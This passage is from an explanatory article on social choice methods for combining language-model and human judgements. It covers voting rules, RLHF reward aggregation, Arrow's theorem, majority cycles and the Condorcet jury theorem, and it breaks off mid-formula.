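# Social choice methods for combining the judgements of language models and human raters

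## What is being combined, and the basic voting rules

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how the preferences or judgements of a group's members can be combined into one collective result. It is usually applied to elections, juries and committees, but in the past few years researchers have also applied it to language models. The problem arises when several models answer the same question and one answer must be chosen, and when people disagree about a model's output but the developer has to train one model on all their judgements.

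A rater is any person or model whose judgement counts, and a response is an answer or output that the raters judge. A preference profile is the full list of the raters' judgements on one question. An aggregation rule turns a profile into a winner, a ranking, a score for each response, or a probability distribution over the responses.

Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began social choice theory in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black with its growth in the twentieth. Borda and Condorcet disagreed about who should win when there are more than two candidates, and the encyclopedia's *Voting Methods* names present-day scholars on each side of this unresolved argument.

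### Finding a fact, settling a disagreement

The same rules serve two different tasks. In a truth-finding task, there is a correct answer and every rater reports on it. The standard example with people is a jury deciding whether the defendant committed the crime. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) describes an example with models, in which panels of language-model agents voted on multiple-choice exam questions. Most questions had four options, so a random guess was right about a quarter of the time. A vote succeeds if it matches the answer key, and there is no need to ask whether the procedure was fair to the agents.

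A preference task has no correct answer. Friends choosing a restaurant can want different things without any of them being mistaken, so an agent that votes on someone's behalf has to vote as that person would. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) describes a vote of this kind that Yang and colleagues ran with 180 people, and a corresponding one they then ran with language-model agents, including GPT-4. The agents' votes shifted with the order of the options and even with the ID number each agent received. GPT-4 also relied on demographic stereotypes of the voters it was meant to imitate.

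Philosophers of democracy call the corresponding views of voting epistemic and procedural. On the epistemic view, a vote expresses a belief about which option is correct by some independent standard, and a good rule tends to select that option. On the procedural view, a good rule has the right properties, such as counting every voter alike. With two options, majority voting is best on both views, though on the epistemic view this requires that the raters err independently and that each does better than a coin flip. With three or more options, the best rule depends on which view one takes.

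Disagreement also means different things in the two tasks. In a truth-finding task, a dissenting vote is quite likely an error, and adding raters should outweigh it. In a preference task, it shows what somebody wants, so the method should avoid drowning it out. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard preference training treats conflicting human labels as noisy observations of a common ground truth, which means it handles every preference task as a truth-finding one. That is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic, but much less so when they are judging an answer about abortion. Many prompts mix the two tasks. For example, a medical answer can be wrong, and it can also be too blunt for some patients but not for others.

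### What a judgement records, and what it leaves out

Raters must give their judgements in some format before a voting rule can combine them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want a format that is natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. They note that sorting responses alphabetically would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about anyone's values. Four formats cover most current practice, and each loses some information.

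The least informative kind of judgement is a label, where the rater picks one answer or gives a single response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A pick does not show how the other responses compare, so the second-best and the worst look alike. Thumbs ratings sort responses into two groups, with no order within either. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), such ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, but comparisons are far better for ordering the top few responses once it is clear which those are.

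A pairwise comparison records that a rater prefers one response to another, but not whether either response is good or how much better the preferred one is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both cases, so the data look identical. They also prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can always select the model that a person would most prefer, because that choice depends on trade-offs between prompts, such as a safer medical answer on one against better style on another, which comparisons don't capture. Their theorem concerns a single person with consistent preferences, so the problem exists even without disagreement between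 raters.

Comparisons have a second weakness when the rater is a model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that putting two responses side by side magnifies small differences of tone and style. The same judge can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A ranking puts all the responses in order at once, so one ranking of five responses gives the same information as ten pairwise comparisons. It still doesn't show how strong each preference is, and a long list is tiring to rank. Developers who collect rankings often split them into pairs for training. The Plackett-Luce model extends the training mathematics to whole rankings, but practitioners use it far less, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

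Numerical scores let a rater show a large gap between two responses, for example by giving one a 9 and the other a 2, but one person's 7 may be another person's 5. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) analyses raters whose cut-offs between grades are unknown, and concludes that a fine-grained ranking takes many more ratings than it would comparisons. Scores also produce ties. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, try to reduce these by having the judge write down what a response lacks and computing a number from that text. Averages of scores on a five-point scale are also questionable, because the points are not quantities, and a response that scores 1 is not five times worse than one that scores 5.

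Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to swap the worse response for the better one, across more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took only 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Some advantage was to be expected, since only the first model had trained on the kind of data used in the test, but the size of the gap suggests that the amounts carry real information about strength of preference. However, there were few labellers, and the payments were hypothetical.

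Using only one format may also be unnecessary. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies a simple setting in which collecting both ratings and comparisons gives more accurate results than collecting only one kind on the same budget.

### The basic rules on one profile

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the basic rules do not all pick the same winner. Five people rank the one-word responses red, blue and green. Two of them rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green.

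Plurality picks the response with the most first places, which here is blue, with three. Majority rule requires more than half of the first places, so blue also wins under that rule, with three out of five. If the first places had split two, two and one, majority rule would have produced no winner.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three responses, a rater gives 2 points to the top one, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last. Red gets 2 points from each of two raters and 1 from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 2 points from each of three raters and none from the other two, for a total of 6. Green gets a total of 2, so Red wins.

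We can also get the same totals by holding a head-to-head vote between every two responses and adding up the votes each response receives. This method matters more for language models because it needs only comparisons. Red gets 2 votes against blue and 5 against green, again 7 in total. Each response is compared ten times (five raters, two opponents), so raters prefer red to another response 70% of the time on average, blue 60% and green 20%.

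Condorcet looked at the same head-to-head votes and asked who wins them. Blue beats red by 3 to 2 and beats green by 3 to 2. A response that beats every other one in this way is a Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule turns the idea into a score by counting the head-to-head votes that a response wins, and it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. (There may be none, since majorities can run in a circle.)

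| Rule | What it counts | Red | Blue | Green | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 2 | 3 | 0 | Blue |
| Borda | Points by position | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| Copeland | Head-to-head votes won | 1 | 2 | 0 | Blue |

So a response that a majority ranks first loses under Borda, because Borda adds up margins while Copeland only counts wins. Blue's two wins are narrow, while red's one win is 5 to 0 over green, which nobody ranks first. Without green, the same five people give blue 3 points and red 2.

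Maura-Rivero and colleagues find Borda's choice of red counterintuitive, since three of the five people wanted blue. But red has some merit, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. If the three blue supporters would be almost as happy with red, red is probably the better choice for the group. If the two red supporters hardly care which option wins, blue is probably better. The rankings can't show which is the case because they leave out strength of preference. Borda in effect uses an option's position in each ranking as a rough guess at that strength, and Copeland does not.

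It also matters what the five people are trying to do. If one of the colours were the correct answer to a question, there would be a statistical case for the Borda count. H. Peyton Young showed that, under a suitable model of how voters err, the count can serve as a maximum-likelihood estimate of the best candidate.

Plurality's result looks reasonable in this profile partly by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which plurality, Condorcet's rule and the Borda count each choose a different winner. Eight voters rank the plurality winner first, and the other 13 rank it last. A second candidate, the Condorcet winner, beats every rival head to head, and a third has the highest Borda score, 44 against the Condorcet winner's 38.

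### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use people's comparisons to change a model's behaviour. It starts with a set of prompts and some sampled responses to each. Human raters see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one.

The developer then fits a reward model, a neural network that gives any response y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

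P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + exp(−(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))))

Each term is close to zero when the preferred response already scores far higher, and grows when the scores are the wrong way round.

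Unlike the example of five people ranking three colours, real datasets typically hold only one comparison of any given pair, as Whitfill and Slocum note. The reward model has to fill in the rest, generalising to responses the raters did not see, to new prompts, and to people who never took part. The formula also has a score for each response but no term for the rater, so the fitted scores do not distinguish disagreement from error. Suppose 73% of raters firmly prefer y and 27% firmly prefer y′. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1. It would also be 1 if all the raters preferred y but each picked y′ by mistake 27% of the time. Fitting the reward model is therefore already a way of combining votes, and it behaves much like a Borda count.

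In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The aim is a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even when the reward model has scored it wrongly. In the ideal case where training finds the exact optimum, the penalty makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times exp(β × r(x, y)).

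A larger β therefore makes the policy favour higher-scoring responses more strongly. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring one becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 10. A slight lead for one response among divided raters can make the policy give that response almost every time, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that small aggregation errors in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

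Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. DPO usually keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so the question of how it combines conflicting raters' judgements remains.

RLHF is also no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics. A model judge assesses a response on each of several written criteria, and the training procedure combines the results into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggested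 in 2024 that written principles could themselves act as voters, each with its own ranking of the responses, and the criteria in a rubric fit that description fairly well.

### How social choice reached language models

Computer scientists have held a regular workshop on computational social choice since 2006, but for most of that time the field had little to do with training AI systems. The first links to language models came in 2022, when Bakker and colleagues used a simulated collective decision. In 2023 Mishra applied Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF, and Siththaranjan and colleagues found that RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count. A workshop in Berkeley that December brought researchers from the two fields together, and its discussions led to the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues.

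The paper's central claim is that a developer who trains on conflicting judgements is already aggregating preferences, in an opaque and possibly flawed way, and would do better to choose the rule deliberately. The paper predicts that this would make the system fairer, feedback on questions of fact more accurate, and public acceptance wider. It supports these claims with argument and earlier theory, and reports no new experiments.

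Voting rules have been proposed for use with language models in three ways. The simplest adds one step to RLHF. A small jury, rather than one rater, ranks the responses to each prompt, an explicit voting rule merges the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. This makes the rule visible but requires several raters for every prompt. A more ambitious version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would score a response. The developer then runs the model over a representative sample of those characteristics and combines the predicted scores. The most radical version leaves out fine-tuning. When a user asks something, the system would generate many candidate responses, simulate a vote among predicted raters and return the winner.

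The last two designs save human labour, but they depend on predicted people voting as real people would. Yang and colleagues got stereotyped ballots from GPT-4, which is a reason for caution. That was an early model, and later ones may well do better, but their predictions would still need to be checked against actual people.

Two years after the position paper, Halpern and colleagues added a complication that does not arise in elections. In preference training, the voting rule produces a reward model, which is then used to score responses nobody compared and to train a policy that was never put to a vote, whereas an election ends once the rule selects a winner. The policy can therefore lack desirable properties even if the rule has all of them at the reward stage.

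## Majority cycles, Arrow's theorem and inconsistent collective judgements

In the example with three colours, blue beat both rivals head to head, but some profiles have no such winner. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each vote is 2 to 1, and together they form a majority cycle, although every rater is consistent. Each response gets 3 Borda points and wins one head-to-head vote, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule both end in a three-way tie.

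No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, but the majority prefers C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits this profile by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts a 50-50 split on every pair when the real split is 67 to 33. With equal rewards, RLHF leaves the relative probabilities of the three responses unchanged, so the starting model in effect determines which of them is most likely.

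Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. This holds for any reward model, not just Bradley-Terry, because it requires only that the majority's choice has the higher score. They also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

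### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether a cleverer rule could always turn individual rankings into a sensible collective one. His theorem of 1950 shows that, with at least three responses and two raters, no rule meets all of these conditions, which Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, set out for the ranking of language models:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
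- **Social ordering:** the result is a complete ranking with no cycles, though it may contain ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every rater prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of A and B depends only on how each rater orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no rater whose preferences always prevail.

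The majority cycle shows why these conditions conflict. A group of raters is decisive if the collective ranking follows them whenever they agree about a pair, whatever the others prefer. Suppose raters 1 and 2 are decisive together, and the three raters submit the rankings in the table. Raters 1 and 2 both put B above C, so the collective ranking must too. If it also puts A above C, it follows rater 1 against raters 2 and 3, who prefer C to A. If it does not, A ends up below B, and the ranking follows rater 2 against raters 1 and 3, who prefer A to B. Either way, the collective ranking follows one rater against the other two on some pair, and by independence it does so whenever the three raters have those same preferences about that pair.

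This power then extends to other pairs. Suppose rater 1 can secure A over C alone, and ranks A first, C second and B third, while the other two raters put C first. The collective ranking has A above C because of rater 1, and C above B because everyone agrees. A must therefore rank above B, even if both other raters prefer B to A. By independence, rater 1 can then secure A over B alone. Repeating this step covers every pair, which makes rater 1 a dictator.

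We still have to show that some pair is decisive. All three raters are decisive together by the Pareto condition, and splitting them into a single rater and a pair shows, in the same way, that one of those two groups must be decisive. In larger panels, repeating this step reduces the decisive group to one rater, the dictator. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes later proofs that Arrow's theorem formally generalises Condorcet's paradox.

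Every usable rule therefore gives something up. Head-to-head majority voting keeps independence but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Borda and Copeland always produce a ranking but give up independence. In the colour example, red won the Borda count by 7 points to 6. If the two red supporters move green from second place to last, blue wins by 8 to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Copeland also violates independence. A and B are tied in the table above, but if rater 3 moves C from first place to last, A leads B by two wins to one, even though nobody has changed their view of A against B.

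Gordienko and colleagues found both ranking reversals and majority cycles in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on 57 exam subjects. They treated accuracy, speed and output length as three voters. On a history exam, they averaged each model's rank on these metrics and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the list. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth and fell behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Majority voting over the metrics produced a cycle among some models in 51 subjects.

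### The discursive dilemma

Majority judgements can also contradict each other when raters answer connected yes-or-no questions. Suppose a response is acceptable only if it is both accurate and harmless.

| | Accurate? | Harmless? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three raters find the response accurate and two find it harmless, but two of the three reject it. Each rater has applied the definition correctly, but the majority judgements are inconsistent with it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces this discursive dilemma to legal scholarship by Kornhauser and Sager, who noticed it in courts with several judges. In a typical case, the judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it.

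The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results, so the response above passes. The conclusion-based procedure takes a majority vote only on the verdict, so the response fails. As *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes, this procedure leaves the premises unspecified. A developer who uses it learns that the response is unacceptable but gets no collective view of why. The premise-based procedure gives reasons, but someone must first decide which questions are the premises.

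When every criterion must be met, the premise-based procedure is more lenient than the conclusion-based one. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that any case that passes the conclusion-based test also passes the premise-based one, but not the reverse. For example, if there are three criteria and each of three raters objects to a different one, every criterion passes by 2 to 1, so the premise-based procedure passes the response even though all three raters reject it.

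Which procedure makes fewer mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose three raters judge accuracy and harmlessness independently and are right 80% of the time on each. If the response is accurate and harmless, the premise-based procedure passes it about 80% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure about 70%. If the response is accurate but harmful, the premise-based procedure wrongly passes it about 9% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure about 7%. This is some reason to prefer the conclusion-based procedure when passing a harmful response is much worse than rejecting a good one.

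In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two propositions and their conjunction. No rule for such a set can accept every consistent combination of judgements, count all raters equally, apply the same standard to every proposition, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

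The three raters above show why. If two votes out of three are enough to establish a proposition, the group holds that the response is accurate, harmless and unacceptable. If two votes are not enough, the group must accept the opposite proposition with only one vote, because it has to answer every question. It then holds that the response is inaccurate, harmful and acceptable. The premise-based procedure avoids these inconsistencies by applying different standards to premises and conclusions, and the conclusion-based procedure avoids them by leaving questions unanswered.

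Scoring a rubric item by item is a premise-based procedure if the raters vote on each item and the response must pass them all. The result may then differ from the raters' overall verdicts even if nobody has made an error. Rubrics that add up points avoid this problem, because averaging each item across raters and then adding the averages gives the same total as adding up each rater's points and then averaging. The dilemma returns if items are decided by majority vote, or if a single failed item fails the whole response.

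### How likely a cycle is in theory

A language model can produce any number of responses to a prompt, and more responses mean more chances for a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that with n responses and at least three raters,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The simplest version assumes impartial culture, meaning that each rater independently draws a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely.

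The probability rises so fast because the responses can be split into many separate groups of three, any of which may form a cycle. With three raters, a group forms a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible profiles. Under impartial culture, this happens 5.6% of the time, and the groups are independent. Thirty responses make ten groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%.

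Impartial culture is unrealistic because it makes a good answer and gibberish equally popular. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must lie between two fixed bounds, and the constants now depend on those bounds and the number of raters.

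This version is more realistic, but it supports a weaker conclusion about people. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers response i to response j is λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the population as a whole has no cycle and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights differ, a large enough panel would recover the true order. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a jury of three ranking hundreds of responses, but it isn't evidence that human preferences are cyclic.

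There can also be a Condorcet winner when some of the other responses form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and the fourth beats each of them with majorities of between 51% and 53%. This cycle rules out a reward model that agrees with every majority, but a developer who only wants the best response can ignore it. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, however, there must be a cycle.

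The chance of a Condorcet winner also goes to zero as responses are added, but much more slowly. With m raters and n responses, it shrinks roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. For three raters the rate is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves the chance. Sauermann proved this rate in 2022 for impartial culture and odd numbers of raters, and Liu and colleagues show that it also holds for the Luce model, up to logarithmic factors.

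These limits matter little when there are only a handful of responses. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the chance of having no Condorcet winner among three alternatives at 1 in 16 for a large electorate, if every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. However, *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that, under impartial culture, near-ties on every pair make a Condorcet winner much less likely. Several samples from one model may well be this close in quality.

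### Cycles in real judgements

Real groups agree more than random ones do. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of its elections, many of which are rankings from sport and other fields rather than political votes. Another 8% have a candidate who ties some contests but loses none. The remaining 6% must contain a cycle, because every candidate loses to somebody. These shares vary a lot by subject. In rankings of cities, only 37% have a Condorcet winner and another 28% have an unbeaten candidate with ties, which leaves 35% with a cycle.

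Most preference datasets for language models cannot reveal a majority cycle, because they have only one comparison per pair of responses and a majority needs several. Researchers who want cyclic data have therefore had to construct it. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes responses scored on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and selects triples in which each response beats the next on a different quality. These triples are useful for testing whether a training method can learn cycles, but they do not show how often people's votes produce them.

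The closest human evidence concerns whole models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses votes on four kinds of task from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the outputs of two models. Majorities were cyclic for image generation and vision tasks, and acyclic for text and search. All four datasets had a Condorcet winner. In the image-generation data, three models form a cycle with majorities of only 51% to 52%, which sampling error could easily produce. A fourth model beats each of them with a majority of at least 60%.

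Cycles are better documented for model judges, where they can occur within one rater. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the responses of three models in pairs. Its preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, only slightly below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, showing each pair in both orders, no cycles remained among 20 models. Both judges are old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

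Some of this inconsistency is more than noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in pairs, varying the wording and the order. In a moral dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across models and tasks, a single ranking with independent random noise could not account for the choices. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted held-out choices better.

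If that is right, one model can behave like a small panel whose members disagree, and repeated sampling can produce a majority cycle for the same reason that three people can. The number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and the equivalent of nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The mixture only describes the choices, and Chawla and colleagues do not claim to have found separate rankings inside the models.

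### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that Arrow's theorem leaves no unique voting rule for aligning a model democratically through RLHF, and that a theorem by Amartya Sen makes it impossible to align a model with everyone. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

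The first claim goes further than Arrow's theorem, which shows only that equal treatment of raters cannot be combined with the other conditions. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all count raters equally. In Mishra's own example, 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. These rankings form a majority cycle, though he doesn't mention it, with 55% preferring output 1 to output 2, 75% preferring 2 to 3, and 70% preferring 3 to 1. Plurality picks output 2, and a runoff that first eliminates output 3 picks output 1. (Mishra's text appears to swap the two winners.) This difference is a good argument for disclosing the rule, but it doesn't show that every rule is indefensible. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) defends a method that discards the narrowest majority in each cycle, which here is the 55% for output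 1 over output 2, leaving output 2 unbeaten. The method satisfies a weaker form of independence, which lets the collective verdict on a pair change if new or stronger cycles involve that pair.

Sen's theorem concerns private matters. In his example, a person who wants pink walls at home should have them even if the majority prefers white. Sen proved that no rule can always let two people each decide one such matter and also respect unanimous preferences. Mishra applies this to the statements that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Rater A decides between 1 and 3, and rater B decides between 2 and 3.

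These rankings do not produce a conflict, because output 2 respects both rights and the raters do not both prefer another output to it. The conflict appears if B ranks them 1, 2, 3. Then A's right requires 3 to rank above 1, both raters prefer 1 to 2, and B's right requires 2 to rank above 3. The theorem is sound, but it applies to RLHF only if individual raters have a private claim over what a shared model tells everyone, which is hard to defend for a statement about a political party.

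Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, respond that results about elections need adjusting before they apply to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voters can usually rank them all, whereas in RLHF the possible responses are endless and each rater sees only a few. Dai and Fleisig also call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as showing that direct public input is untenable, because the conditions that matter depend on the decision.

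This reply is fair, but not all of the differences make aggregation easier. A reward model scores every response, so RLHF has to produce the complete ranking that Arrow's theorem requires, whereas an election only has to produce a winner and can tolerate a cycle among the losers. RLHF can hardly satisfy independence, because a reward model has to learn about responses A and B from comparisons of other responses in order to score new ones. RLHF therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility result as the Borda count does, by violating independence. It has a similar drawback, since the order of A and B can depend on which other responses the developer happened to sample.

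Dai and Fleisig also restate the Condorcet condition for scores. Their version requires a response to score higher than another if raters give it a higher numerical reward on average. Averages cannot form a cycle, but the condition no longer depends on how many raters prefer each response. Suppose the three raters in the opening example give these scores out of 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
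| Rater 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 6.3 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

Averaging puts B first, although two of the three raters prefer A to B. It also satisfies independence in the relevant sense, because the order of A and B depends only on their own scores. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, since it covers rules that use only rankings. However, averaging requires one rater's points to mean the same as another's.

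Another way around Arrow's theorem is to drop universal domain. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed that majority voting on them produces no cycles. The opening example cannot fit this pattern, because each of its three responses is some rater's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle response last. Gordienko and colleagues tested the condition on HELM MMLU, again with metrics as voters, and found that it held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Human raters may well satisfy it when one quality dominates, such as length or bluntness, but this is less plausible when they weigh accuracy, tone and caution differently. For those prompts,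 a developer can also stop requiring a ranking and randomise over the responses in the cycle.

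## Majority voting over model answers and the problem of shared errors

Majority cycles can occur, and Arrow's theorem applies, only when there are at least three options. On a yes-no question, majority voting always gives a consistent answer. If the question has a correct answer, majority voting can be judged by how often it picks that answer, which depends on how accurate the raters are and how often they make the same mistakes.

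### The Condorcet jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of raters, n, vote on a yes-no question. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 of them are, which happens with probability

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick which j raters are right. For nine raters who are each right 68% of the time, the chance that exactly five are right is 19.2%. The chances for six, seven, eight and nine are 27.2%, 24.8%, 13.2% and 3.1%. These add up to just over 87%, so the majority does much better than any of its members.

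Condorcet proved in 1785 that if p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises as the panel grows and approaches 100%. To see why it rises, suppose two more raters join. They can change the result only if one side was ahead by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. Write m for (n − 1)/2. The newcomers correct a wrong majority with probability C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(m + 1) × p², and overturn a right one with probability C(n, m) × p^(m + 1) × (1 − p)^m × (1 − p)². The difference is

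C(n, m) × (p(1 − p))^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

which is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it. Going from one rater to three at 68% adds 7.8 percentage points. A panel of raters who are usually wrong gets worse as it grows.

The majority's accuracy approaches 100% because the share of correct votes in a large panel settles close to p, the accuracy of each rater. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives an upper bound of exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²) on the chance that a majority of n raters is wrong. For 101 raters who are each correct 68% of the time, the bound is 0.14%.

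The theorem also assumes that the raters are equally good. If they aren't, adding raters can hurt even when their errors are independent. For example, if two raters who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each rater copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is as accurate as the raters, the correlation between any two raters' votes is π². Suppose that accuracy is 68%. When the leader is wrong, a rater votes correctly only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability 0.68 × (1 − π). This drops below one half once π exceeds 0.26, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.07. Beyond that point, a very large panel is right exactly when the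 leader is, so it is right 68% of the time, the same as a single rater.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so a misconception in that text can affect all of them.

### Repeated samples from one model

A developer with only one model can still hold a vote by sampling several answers to each question. Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. The model writes several chains of reasoning, with some randomness in each, and the most common final answer wins.

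A model's samples for a given question are independent, but its chance of being right varies between questions. Suppose it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time. With enough samples, the correct answer is almost certain to win the vote. If the wrong answers instead come up 50% and 10% of the time, taking more samples makes the more common wrong answer almost certain to win. As the number of samples grows, accuracy over a whole test therefore converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

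Two models with the same accuracy can thus gain very different amounts from voting. If a model has a 68% chance of being right on every yes-no question, voting takes it towards 100%. If it is always right on 68% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. Fortuna and Bertalanič turn this into a limit on the gain. On a yes-no question that the model gets right with probability p, voting moves the accuracy to either 0 or 1, whichever is closer, and so changes it by at most 2p(1 − p). Averaged over questions, the change is at most

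2 × a × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

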